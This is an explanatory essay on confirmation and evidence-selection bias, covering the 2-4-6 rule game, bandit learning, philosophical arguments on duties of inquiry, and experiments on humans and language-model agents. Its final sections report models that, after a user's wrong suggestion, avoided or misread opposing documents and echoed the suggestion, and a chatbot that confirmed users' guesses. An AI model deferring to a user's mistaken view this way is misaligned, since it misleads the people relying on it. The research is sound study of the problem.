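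When the chatbot picked triples that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, confidence rose by 9.5 points on average, and 8.4% of people ended with the right rule. When the triples came from a list of random even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule. Without instructions about which triples to choose, the chatbot had much the same effect as when it had to confirm the guess, with confidence rising by 5.4 points and 5.9% of people finding the rule. Before the final rating, 16% of the random group dropped out, compared with 2% of the confirming group, but too few people dropped out to explain the difference in confidence.

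The people whose confidence rose were not necessarily reasoning badly, because the value of an example as evidence depends on how it was chosen. Of the 161,700 rising triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, only 48 consist of even numbers rising by two. If 8-10-12 were drawn at random from all the triples that fit the hidden rule, it would be about 3,400 times (161,700/48) as probable under A as under B. If someone picked it because it fits A, it is no evidence of whether A or B is true. Batista and Griffiths argue that users can be misled without any bias of their own if they mistake an example picked this way for a random one.

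They also prove that such users learn nothing as a group. Suppose 100 people each give rule A a probability of 0.80. Eighty name A to a chatbot and twenty name B, and the chatbot gives each person a random triple that fits the rule they named. If they all assume the triple came from the true rule, the eighty become almost certain of A and the twenty of B. The average belief in A is still 0.80, whichever rule is true.

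One-sided tests can also mislead an agent that knows exactly how it chose them, if its hypothesis space omits the true rule. Suppose the agent has never thought of B, and its only alternative to A is C, "the third number is the sum of the first two", which also fits 2-4-6. A predicts "yes" to 8-10-12 and C predicts "no", so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of A. The test distinguishes A from C and the arithmetic is correct, yet after five passes the agent has odds of 4 × 9⁵ (again 236,196 to 1) on a false rule.

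More varied tests would at least have revealed a problem. The triple 1-2-3 fits C but not A. If the agent alternated between 8-10-12 and 1-2-3, it would mostly get "yes" for both. Under either hypothesis, about half of the answers would then have to be wrong, when only one in ten should be. That would be a good reason to look for a third rule. If the agent tests only 8-10-12, the answers fit A as well as they fit the true rule.

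### Why an ideal learner may stop looking

So far the agent's only goal has been to find the rule. Most agents also have a job to do, and every test takes time or money that they could spend on it. Even an unbiased agent that plans ahead perfectly may then stop gathering the evidence that would correct its mistaken belief.

Suppose the agent in the number game earns one point for each "yes" to a triple like 8-10-12 and two points for each "yes" to a triple like 1-2-3. If it asks about 8-10-12, it earns an average of 0.9 points a turn, whichever rule is true. If it asks about 1-2-3, it averages 1.8 points if B is true but only 0.2 if A is true. The agent gives A a probability of 0.80, so it expects 0.52 points from asking about 1-2-3. That is 0.38 points less than it would expect from asking about 8-10-12, but it would gain information that could double its earnings later.

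Whether the information from 1-2-3 is worth getting depends on the agent's patience. If a point loses 10% of its value for every turn the agent waits, the best policy is to try 1-2-3. But if the first answer is "no", belief in A rises to 0.97, and the best policy is then to return to 8-10-12 for good. Since B is true, a "no" is always an error, but the agent can't know this. Counting every sequence of answers that would make it give up, the agent has a one in nine chance of abandoning 1-2-3. Its belief never changes after that, because testing 8-10-12 can't distinguish A from B. If a point lost 30% of its value per turn, the best policy would be never to try 1-2-3.

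Economists know this problem from Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player must learn by pulling them. In Rothschild's version, the player is a shop choosing among a limited number of prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that even a shop that follows the best possible policy is not certain to learn the true demand.

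Harrison and colleagues studied a less far-sighted seller, who always sets the price that looks best for the next customer. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so the customer's decision gives no evidence about which is right. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds will think 1 is the best price, and will keep charging it without learning which formula is right.

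A seller can reach that belief from a different starting point. If she starts at even odds and the second formula is true, her belief is certain to approach two-thirds and stay there. If the first is true, this happens half the time. She then keeps charging about 1, although the best price is 1.33 under the second formula and 0.78 under the first. If she avoided prices close to 1, her belief would approach the truth exponentially fast.

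Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a learner that always takes the best-looking option can get stuck on an inferior one, even if the true hypothesis is among those it considers. This can happen when there is a decoy, a false hypothesis that makes an inferior option look best and correctly predicts how well that option will do. In the number game with points, A is a decoy for B. It makes 8-10-12 look best and correctly predicts 0.9 points a turn, so an agent that keeps choosing 8-10-12 never sees a reason to doubt A. Their proof assumes that the learner has tried each option once, and the chance of getting stuck may be very small. For ordinary bandits, where trying one lever gives no information about another, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes earlier proofs that the chance can remain substantial even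 after many initial tries.

None of these learners has evidence-selection bias. They choose what pays, and agreement with their beliefs is a side effect.

The same trap exists when the unknown is how other people would behave. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which every player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Her beliefs about what would happen if she acted differently can be false, and repeating the same actions will never reveal the error. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such false beliefs "superstitions". For example, two shops might keep their prices high because each believes that a price cut would start a ruinous price war. Both may be wrong, but neither will find out as long as both keep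 their prices high.

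## Whether one-sided evidence gathering is irrational

An agent that asks only about 8-10-12 never learns that its rule is false. Its beliefs still match its evidence at every point, unlike those of an agent that halves the weight of unwelcome answers. Philosophers disagree about whether the first agent is also irrational or has only made a poor practical choice.

### The argument that gathering evidence is only practical

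A standard is **epistemic** if it concerns knowledge and reasonable belief, rather than morality or getting what one wants. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) defends the epistemic standard that a belief is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. Evaluation bias directly violates this standard. For example, a doctor who gives a positive test result too little weight ends up with a belief that doesn't fit her evidence.

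Evidence-selection bias seems to break no such rule:

1. What it is rational to believe depends only on the evidence one has.
2. Choosing a test is an action, not a belief.
3. So a poor choice of tests is at most a practical failing.

Flores and Woodard (2023) reject this conclusion in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, but they quote several philosophers who hold similar views. Thomas Kelly wrote that the reasons for running an experiment depend on one's goals, while what to believe once the results are in does not. Richard Feldman treated whether to gather more evidence as a moral or prudential question. Brian Hedden pointed out that nobody is rationally required to spend the rest of their life reading Wikipedia, and Stewart Cohen thought that demanding further evidence confuses rationality with curiosity.

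The first premise is plausible if taken narrowly. *Robust Justification* explains that, for evidentialists, two people with the same evidence are equally justified. Suppose one doctor orders all the right tests, and a careless colleague happens to find the same results in a chart. Both seem equally justified in the diagnosis, but it doesn't follow that they inquired equally well.

The conclusion that one-sided evidence gathering is not irrational depends on the further assumption that epistemic standards apply only to beliefs. Flores and Woodard point out that the evidentialist rule, that people should fit their beliefs to their evidence, can be true without being complete. People might also have to gather that evidence well.

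Flores and Woodard think a defender who applies epistemic standards only to states of mind, and never to actions, would rule out too much. Most philosophers would call "Drop a belief when you get decisive evidence against it" an epistemic rule, even though following it means doing something. Drawing an inference can also take more effort than typing a question into a search engine.

People are also sometimes wrong about what evidence they have, as when they misjudge their own feelings. They often know of evidence they haven't gathered, such as a second newspaper they could check. Flores and Woodard conclude that responding to evidence and gathering it differ only in degree on these points, and they challenge their opponents to find a deeper difference.

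Kelly's point about goals is the best candidate. What the doctor wants seems to affect whether a test is worth running, but it doesn't affect how far the result should move her belief.

### What free evidence is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with a decision to make should never prefer to avoid free evidence. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931. The proof compares two quantities:

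value of deciding now = max Σ P(H) × U(act, H)

value of looking first = Σ P(result) × max Σ P(H | result) × U(act, H)

U is how good an act is if H is true, and "max" means choosing the best act. Looking first can't be worth less than acting right away, because the person can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway.

Take the doctor at even odds between heart failure and a clot, whose test is positive for 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Let the right treatment be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If she treats at once, her expected value is 0.50. If she tests first, she treats for a clot after a positive result and for heart failure after a negative one, which is worth

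0.3 × 5/6 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.70

The barely diagnostic question, with its 68% and 72% answers, is worth only 0.52. Good's theorem implies that either question is better than nothing here. But if she can have only one and picks this one because she expects to like the answer, she does worse by her own probabilities.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The evidence costs nothing, including time and attention.
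- The person always chooses the act with the highest expected value.
- She updates by Bayes' rule, and expects to.
- Looking doesn't change the facts on which the success of her acts depends.

Schwarz emphasises in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false without such conditions. For example, asking a friend whether she is planning a surprise party can spoil the party. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under several plausible decision theories, the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

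Evaluation bias violates the condition about updating. Suppose the doctor gives a clot a probability of 0.6 but would misread a positive test result as negative. Without the test, she treats for a clot and is right 60% of the time. With the test, she always favours heart failure and is right only 40% of the time. Someone who knows that she misreads evidence can therefore have a good reason not to gather it.

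Good's theorem gives only a practical reason why one-sided testing is usually unwise. If the doctor is already 90% sure of heart failure, even a positive result leaves her 64% sure, so the test can't change the treatment and has no practical value. She might still want a more accurate belief, and running the test lowers her expected error from 0.090 to 0.079, measured by the squared distance between her probability and the truth. But this reason depends on her wanting accuracy, so a defender of the argument can reply that someone who doesn't want it has no reason to gather the evidence.

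### Whether inquirers have duties of their own

Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that people have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence. As Flores and Woodard describe their argument, this duty follows from a more basic duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard find this implausibly strong and doubt that an evidentialist would accept it. If everyone had a duty to believe as many truths as possible, Hedden's Wikipedia reader would be doing only what that duty requires.

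Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, begins with a weaker claim. She uses "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking, to describe anything to do with inquiry. Her central principle is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to do what is necessary to figure it out.

Even this modest principle conflicts with familiar ideas about belief. Suppose Friedman wants to count the windows of the Chrysler Building and has an hour to do it. Most philosophers would say that she is always epistemically permitted to form a belief that her evidence strongly supports, including beliefs about the people walking past. But if she stops to form all of those beliefs, she will lose count and fail to answer her question, so the principle forbids her from doing so.

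One could avoid the conflict by calling the rule for inquiry merely practical, but Friedman replies that a rule can depend on a goal and still be epistemic. Many philosophers think people should follow their evidence as a means to knowledge, and they still regard this as an epistemic requirement. She also asks why epistemology should cover the moment a belief forms but not the search that led to it.

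Friedman's principle rules out some one-sided testing, but not all of it. Someone who wants to know the rule in the number game and asks only about 8-10-12 can never find it, so she violates the principle. Someone who runs weakly informative tests will find it slowly, so she doesn't need better tests unless she faces a deadline. Friedman is inclined towards a stronger principle that requires the best means, which would also rule out slow testing. Both principles apply only to people who want an answer.

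Flores and Woodard use the way people criticise one another to argue that someone can gather evidence badly whether or not she cares about the answer. When she makes an epistemic mistake, others trust her beliefs a little less, but they may blame her for a purely moral mistake without thinking her a worse source of information. For example, they may think an excellent gossip is morally at fault and still go to her for information.

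One of their examples, taken from Nick Hughes, is Levi, who fears that his teammates dislike him. He unconsciously seeks evidence that they like him and avoids evidence that might confirm his fear. Another is Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from Guup, a website that promotes fad diets. Guup recommends coconut oil in coffee. In the example, good science happens to support this, but Guup doesn't present that science. People would still trust Claire less about nutrition once they knew where she got her information.

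One objection to this argument is that people also trust a broken thermometer less, though it has violated no duty. Flores and Woodard answer that lower trust counts as criticism only if it comes with a judgement that the person is to blame. But a defender of the practical view can agree that Levi is to blame and say that he has been imprudent, or unfair to himself, in a way that makes his beliefs unreliable. Flores and Woodard offer their test as a way to detect epistemic rules and don't claim to explain what makes a rule epistemic, so the test is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that any such rules apply to actions.

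Some evidentialists have moved towards a compromise. In *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, McGrath responds to Friedman by separating what one is justified in believing from what one has an epistemic obligation to do. The dissertation *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023) defends evidentialism about justification but adds a separate duty to gather evidence. On such views, Levi's belief may be justified even though he inquired poorly.

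This position seems the most defensible because it keeps the plausible premise about belief without the extra assumption that the argument depends on. The remaining disagreement is mainly about people who don't care whether they are right. On the practical view, someone who only wants agreement, and loses nothing by being wrong, makes no mistake in choosing tests that are likely to agree with her, but Flores and Woodard think she does.

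### When a predictable drift may be rational

A fair reasoner cannot expect a test to raise her confidence on average, yet people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) recalls knowing that one book on his shelf, by Steven Pinker, would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that another, by Thomas Piketty, would make him less optimistic. The standard theory treats such predictable shifts as a sign of irrationality. Dorst argues that they can be rational when the evidence is **ambiguous**, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it.

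In his main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed into an English word. A fair coin determines whether she gets a string with a solution. If she finds "planet", she can be certain that the string has a solution, but if she finds nothing, there may be no word or she may be missing something obvious.

| What happens | Probability | Belief that there is a word, standard model | Belief that there is a word, Dorst's model |
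|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The models differ only when Haley misses a word. Dorst supposes that the string then looks subtly word-like, so she should lean towards thinking there is a word, even though she can't be sure she has noticed a real hint. Her belief is never less accurate than in the standard model, and sometimes more accurate. She should therefore welcome the puzzle, although she can foresee that her belief ought to rise on average.

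In an experiment Dorst also ran, people whose puzzles had solutions when a coin landed heads ended up giving heads an average probability of 57.7%, while people whose puzzles had solutions when it landed tails gave heads 36.3%. The difference was smaller when people instead saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but always clear. This suggests that ambiguity makes people's beliefs diverge, though an experiment can't show that it is rational for them to diverge.

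Dorst applies the same idea to the scrutiny of unwelcome studies. Looking for a flaw is like looking for a word, since finding one settles the matter and finding none leaves doubt. If people are better at spotting flaws in studies they disagree with, they may reasonably expect to learn most by examining those. In his simulations, agents who always scrutinised whichever study they expected to make them most accurate split into opposing camps. These agents chose studies for what they expected to learn, so they don't have evidence-selection bias. One-sided scrutiny and a predictable drift in beliefs are therefore not enough to prove the bias.

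The defence weakens over a long series of puzzles. Haley can start out thinking it 50% likely that more than half of the coins will land heads, and foresee that she will end up almost certain of it. Dorst concedes that this is irrational if every step must improve her expected accuracy on every question. He still counts it as rational by requiring improvement only on the questions she should care about, and by having her forget each string before the next. He also accepts that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides equally.

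*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* rejects Dorst's argument even for a single puzzle. It argues that Haley must observe something, if only a vague feeling that the string looks like a word. She can assign a prior probability to every combination of that feeling and the answer, and the predictable rise disappears once she updates on the feeling. The essay also objects that in Dorst's model a string is word-like exactly when there is a word, so the hint is equivalent to the answer. Dorst would reply that Haley can't tell for certain which signal she received. The dispute is about whether a rational person always knows what she has observed.

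A scheme proposed in a comment on the essay fails to turn the drift into a guaranteed profit. The buyer purchases a bet from Haley for 50 cents that pays a dollar on heads, and arranges to buy a matching bet on tails after her search. If her belief in heads will average 0.58, the second bet should cost about 42 cents, so the buyer would pay about 92 cents in total for a guaranteed dollar. But Haley would refuse to fix that price beforehand, since she still thinks tails has a probability of 0.5. If her later belief sets the price, then whenever the coin landed tails, the buyer pays 67 cents for the second bet and loses 17 cents on the two bets together.

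So the buyer isn't guaranteed a profit, but gains about 8 cents on average by Haley's own starting probabilities. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit her covers only bets with terms fixed in advance, and the buyer's average gain makes it harder to see her later belief as fully rational.

### Believing on evidence known to be one-sided

Dorst reports that Kelly defended one-sided scrutiny only for people who don't realise they are doing it. Someone who knows she looked for flaws only in the study that challenged her view should become less confident in that view if she finds none. Dorst disagrees when the evidence is ambiguous, but when it is clear, a person can calculate how much to correct for the one-sided search.

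Suppose a study of a diet comes out favourable with a probability of 0.6 if the diet works and 0.3 if it doesn't, independently of other studies. Claire starts at even odds, and Guup shows her three favourable studies. At face value they have a likelihood ratio of 2³, or 8, but their true weight depends on how Guup chose them:

| How Guup chose the studies | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the diet works |
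|---|---|---|
| It picked three at random | 8 | 0.89 |
| It had ten, and would show three favourable ones whenever it could | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| It had ten, and showed every favourable one | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The same three studies can be strong support, weak support or evidence against the diet. If Claire knows that Guup shows three favourable studies whenever it can, but thinks Guup was equally likely to have had three or ten studies to choose from, the ratio is about 1.9 and her belief should be 0.65. This is close to the figure for ten studies because a collection of ten is much more likely to contain three favourable studies than a collection of three.

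An inquirer who chooses one-sided tests in advance and then sees every result does not need to correct for the one-sidedness, because the likelihood ratios already reflect how little the tests could reveal. She may still have good reason to run a better test.

If Claire can foresee that reading Guup's critics would lower her confidence on average, the standard theory requires her to lower it now, until she no longer expects reading them to raise or lower it on average. If she has no idea which way they would change it, the fact that she hasn't read them is a reason to read them but not to change her belief.

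## Experiments that separate choosing evidence from judging it

Suppose Claire ends up wrong about the diet. She may have read only the studies on Guup, or she may have read a fair range of studies and misjudged them, and we can't tell which from her final answer. The same problem arises with AI agents. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), which tested agents that operate a chemistry simulator, a wrong answer rarely reveals its own cause. The agent may have made a mistake in the calculation, missed the correct value, or read the correct value and given a different answer anyway.

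Let s be the probability that an inquirer sees the decisive evidence. Let r be the probability of a right answer after seeing it, and u the probability of a right answer without it. Then

P(right answer) = s × r + (1 − s) × u

An agent with s = 0.5, r = 1 and u = 0 is right half the time, and so is an agent with s = 1 and r = 0.5. Better experiments could make the first agent right every time, but they would not help the second, because its s is already 1.

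Researchers have four main ways of telling such cases apart:

| Design | What the researchers do | What they can isolate | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | Give everyone the same evidence and vary only the prior belief | Errors in judging | People with different priors may fairly trust a source differently |
| Free and imposed choice | Let people choose evidence in one condition and choose it for them in another | The effect of being able to choose | The two conditions may contain different evidence |
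| Yoked pairs | Show one learner the tests and results of another | The effect of choosing when the evidence is identical | The tests answer the questions of the learner who chose them |
| Stage record | Log every query, result, document opened and answer | The step at which the evidence is lost | A failure at an early step hides failures at later ones |

Experimenters supplied the evidence to both the physicians who interpreted neutral cues as support for their diagnosis and the students who read about the death penalty.

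### Good questions and misjudged answers

In *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992) tested how people choose questions and how they judge the answers. When choosing a question, people took some account of how informative it was. But when judging the answers, they didn't sufficiently appreciate that one answer to a question can be much more informative than another.

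*Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing* (Rusconi and McKenzie, 2013) reports results from one of the 1992 experiments, which used questions like the following. An imaginary planet has two equally common kinds of invisible creature, Gloms and Fizos. 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos drink gasoline, and a visitor asks a creature whether it does. By the same arithmetic as for the doctor's test, a "yes" should leave the visitor 64% sure that it is a Glom, and a "no" should leave her 83% sure that it is a Fizo. She should therefore be 19 percentage points more confident after a "no" than after a "yes". In the experiment, people's average difference was only 6 points. It was 2 to 4 points when "no" was the stronger answer and 11 points when "yes" was.

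Slowiaczek and colleagues suggested that people confuse the strength of an answer with the usefulness of the question. The difference between 90% and 50% is a good quick guide to whether the question is worth asking. But the percentages of creatures that don't drink gasoline (10% and 50%) also differ by 40 points, so anyone who uses this difference to judge the answers will treat "yes" and "no" as equally strong. Rusconi and McKenzie point out that this doesn't explain why people did worse when "no" was the stronger answer. In their own experiments, people judged the answers better when they also saw the percentages of creatures without each feature. An earlier experiment by McKenzie found a smaller error with familiar material, the heights of men and women. Part of the error may therefore come from how the experiments presented the numbers.

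The error isn't evaluation bias by itself, because it doesn't depend on which hypothesis a person favours. Combined with a habit of choosing certain questions, it can still protect a favourite. Suppose a visitor who hopes to meet a Glom asks about gasoline and lets either answer raise her confidence in the hypothesis it supports to 0.73. She hears "yes" 70% of the time, so her average belief in "Glom" becomes

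0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.59

up from 0.5. If she had asked about a feature that 50% of Gloms and 10% of Fizos have, it would have fallen to 0.41. Both questions have the same expected information gain, so a researcher who examined only her questions would find no fault with them. A researcher who examined only her reading of the answers would find an error that favours neither side. Yet if she habitually asks about features that most Gloms have, she will believe in Gloms too often.

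Teovanović and Berthet tested the same 200 adults on searching for evidence and weighing it. The preference for confirming evidence was much larger in searching (1.18 standard deviations) than in weighing (0.31). They caution that their tasks were designed to measure search and later adapted to measure weighing. They also scored a preference for positive tests in the search tasks as bias, though it isn't necessarily one.

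### Free and imposed choice

In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) asked what changes when people can decide where to look. In their first experiment, 28 people glimpsed two patches of dots, said which had more and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, switching freely between the patches, before answering a second time. People spent more time on the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, even though comparing the patches requires attention to both. The greater the share of time they spent on it, the less likely they were to change their minds.

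In a second experiment, 18 people did the task in two sessions while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. In one session they looked freely. In the other, the computer controlled how long each patch appeared, and in two-thirds of the trials it showed one patch for three times as long as the other. Extra time on the chosen patch was again associated with fewer changes of mind when people looked freely, but not when the computer set the times.

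The researchers also fitted a model in which a patch contributes less evidence while a person is looking away from it:

average evidence for a patch = number of dots × (g + γ × (1 − g))

Here g is the share of looking time spent on that patch. If γ is 1, looking time makes no difference. The average γ was 0.81 with free looking and 0.98 with imposed times. If both patches have 50 dots and one gets 70% of the looking time, the model gives that patch an advantage of about 4 dots in the free session and less than half a dot in the imposed one.

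Kaanders and colleagues conclude that a one-sided sample affects the next decision only if people chose it themselves. Alternatively, people may look longer at a patch because they already intend to pick it again, in which case the looking reflects the decision without influencing it. In the session that imposed looking times regardless of what people believed, looking time had no detectable effect on the next decision.

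The original article argued against this explanation. If looking time merely reflected confidence, it should strongly predict confidence in the second answer, but it had done so only in the first experiment. Two months later, Kaanders and colleagues reported in *Correction* (2022) that they had mistakenly standardised looking times across both sessions together instead of separately. The main results held in the new analysis, but looking time now predicted confidence in the second experiment too. The argument therefore no longer holds, although the article's discussion still relies on the old result.

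The experiment also did not show that free looking did any harm, since accuracy did not differ clearly between the sessions. However, 18 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*, tested for biased choices more cleanly, using data from 32,445 people who played a card game on their phones. Players could pay to turn over cards before betting on one of two rows. The row whose cards had the larger product won in one version, and the row with the smaller product won in another. Each card is equally informative in both versions but favours a different row.

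Suppose the first card is a 2 and the next card on offer is in the same row. Whichever version is being played, one of the rows now has a 76.4% chance of winning. A correct bet earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 50, so betting at once is worth

0.764 × 60 − 0.236 × 50 = 34 points

Turning over another card first is worth 28.8 points in either version, so players should be equally willing to stop in both. But they stopped more often when the card favoured its own row than when it counted against that row, by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points depending on which row the next card was in.

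This is biased stopping with the value of further evidence held equal. But the players had no hypothesis before they saw the first card, and Hunt and colleagues attribute the bias to a basic tendency to approach whatever seems likely to bring a reward. They also found an error in how players used the evidence. After declining to look at another card in a row, players were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to bet on that row, although declining had told them nothing about it.

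Xiao and Yu tested ten language models both when they searched for evidence and when they were given it. When the models searched, putting a document that supported the wrong answer first in the results made them more likely to give that answer. The effect was clear in nine of the ten, ranging from 8 to 66 points. When the models were given all the relevant documents in full, the order had a detectable effect on only one, Qwen3-Next.

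The searching models saw only short extracts and could make only three tool calls, so they may have had less evidence to work with. The result therefore doesn't show that choosing evidence caused the difference. Models given the full evidence didn't always answer correctly either, and GLM-5 declined to choose in about two-thirds of those trials.

### The blicket task

A yoked design keeps the evidence identical across learners. Psychologists have used one with the blicket task, in which a machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which of two rules the machine follows. Any one blicket is enough under the disjunctive rule, while the conjunctive rule requires all the blickets together. With four objects there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so the learner starts with 32 hypotheses.

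Suppose objects 1 and 2 are blickets and the rule is conjunctive. Testing the objects one at a time never switches the machine on. A better plan is to put all four on the machine, which switches it on, and then leave out each object in turn. The machine stays on without object 3 or 4 and goes off without object 1 or 2. These five tests rule out all but one of the 32 hypotheses.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran this task with 306 adults in three equal groups. Explorers chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Each observer watched the tests and results of one explorer. Each proposer planned tests of their own but saw the outcomes of an explorer's tests instead. Under the conjunctive rule, with 51 people in each group, the results were:

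| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Observers had the same evidence as explorers, so better evidence cannot explain the explorers' higher scores. Explorers may have done better because their tests addressed the hypotheses they had in mind, while an observer may have been wondering about something else. Explorers could also continue until they were satisfied, whereas observers had to stop when the explorer did. The proposers' very low score suggests that planning tests doesn't help people who can't see the results. It may also reflect confusion, since proposers who mistook another test's outcome for their own would have learned something false.

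The experiment shows that choosing can help people use evidence. It doesn't measure confirmation bias, because nobody began with a favoured hypothesis.

Only the humans were tested in yoked pairs; the six language models, all from 2025, did the task only as explorers. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the conjunctive rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 human explorers. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, did so in only one trial. Samiei and colleagues write that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but the experiment can't show this because no models were observers. They also write that models lag behind the top human explorers under the conjunctive rule. That comparison is unfair to the models because the top explorers were defined as those who made no mistakes.

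### One record, seven readers

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different task to provide something close to a yoked comparison for AI. Seven language models were given simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits before naming the fault. In 43 of the organisms, at least one other fault also fitted the initial symptoms, but an experiment could distinguish it from the true one.

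Agents had a weak preference for informative experiments. In these organisms, 24.1% of the experiments they chose could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. Agents still ran at least one informative experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

Gogleva and colleagues then had all seven models read the same 43 records, each from one investigation of a different organism, almost always by Claude Opus 4.6. The models were right in 37 to 77% of cases with these shared records, compared with 9 to 58% in their own investigations. Poor evidence had therefore caused some of the failures, especially for the weaker models, but many failures remained when the evidence was shared.

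To find out why, the researchers gave the models more help with the same records:

| What the model received with the record | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 37–77% |
| The true fault and one rival to choose between | 51–74% |
| Both faults and what each predicted for every experiment | 88–100% |

Guessing between two faults would be right 50% of the time, so some models hardly benefited from the record until they also had the predictions. They could find the decisive result and interpret it, but they struggled to work out what each hypothesis predicted. An agent needs these predictions, the probabilities P(result | hypothesis), to calculate both the likelihood ratio and the expected information gain. If it can't work them out, it will choose tests badly and judge results badly, even if it isn't attached to any hypothesis.

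Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, using a budget for observations and experiments. The researchers traced each error to one of four steps: designing an experiment that isolates an effect, covering every candidate, collecting enough data, and resolving conflicting evidence. They attributed 94.5% of errors to the first three steps.

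That figure depends on how Liu and colleagues classify errors. They attribute each error to the earliest step that failed, so when an agent never tested a variable, the error isn't counted as one of judgement, even if the agent would have misread the result. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many errors better experiments would have prevented.

Supplying the evidence tests judgment more directly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received experiments that changed one variable and held the other candidates fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the other variables also changed, it did so in only 9, even though it could run more experiments. It judged the controlled evidence well but often failed to notice or make up for the limits of the uncontrolled evidence.

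Gogleva and colleagues' method tends to err in the other direction. It counts a session as having useful evidence if one experiment could rule out one rival. Yet for 15 of the 39 organisms whose rivals could all be ruled out, doing so took more than one experiment. Some sessions that look like failures of judgement may therefore have lacked part of the evidence.

The tasks also differ. In the simulated organisms, changing a single gene was usually informative, while Liu and colleagues' agents had to hold several variables fixed at once, which many never did. Both experiments show where agents made errors, but neither measured whether agents chose tests in order to confirm their hypotheses.

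### From the query to the answer

Xiao and Yu came closer in their experiment where the user made a wrong suggestion. It used 200 collections of documents about invented people and works. In each, three firsthand records named the true author of a work, three later records named someone else, and the remaining documents were irrelevant. A model could make up to eight tool calls. Each search returned up to three titles with short extracts, and opening a document showed its full text.

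The user named the wrong person as the likely author, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points this lowered three rates, compared with trials in which the model received only the question. The rates are how often the model answered correctly, how often a document against the suggestion appeared in the search results, and how often the model opened one. A negative number means the rate rose.

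| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding opposing documents | Fall in opening them | Where the loss appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Retrieval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Retrieval |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | After opening |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After opening |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After opening |
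| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No loss detected |

Xiao and Yu also tested a tenth model, Fable 5, but left it out of these results because many of its responses were empty, more often in one condition than in the other.

The same suggestion therefore caused errors at different steps in GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely found a document that opposed a wrong suggestion, but in the 66 wrong-suggestion trials where it opened one, it never gave the suggested answer. Qwen3-Next usually had an opposing document in its search results but didn't open it.

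Among trials in which the model opened an opposing document, the share where it named the wrong author rose with a suggestion from 5% to 18% for Haiku 4.5, from 1% to 25% for GLM-5, and from 23% to 45% for MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax M2.5 therefore often misjudged the documents even without a suggestion. An instruction that made it open more opposing documents lowered its accuracy, which also points to a problem with judging.

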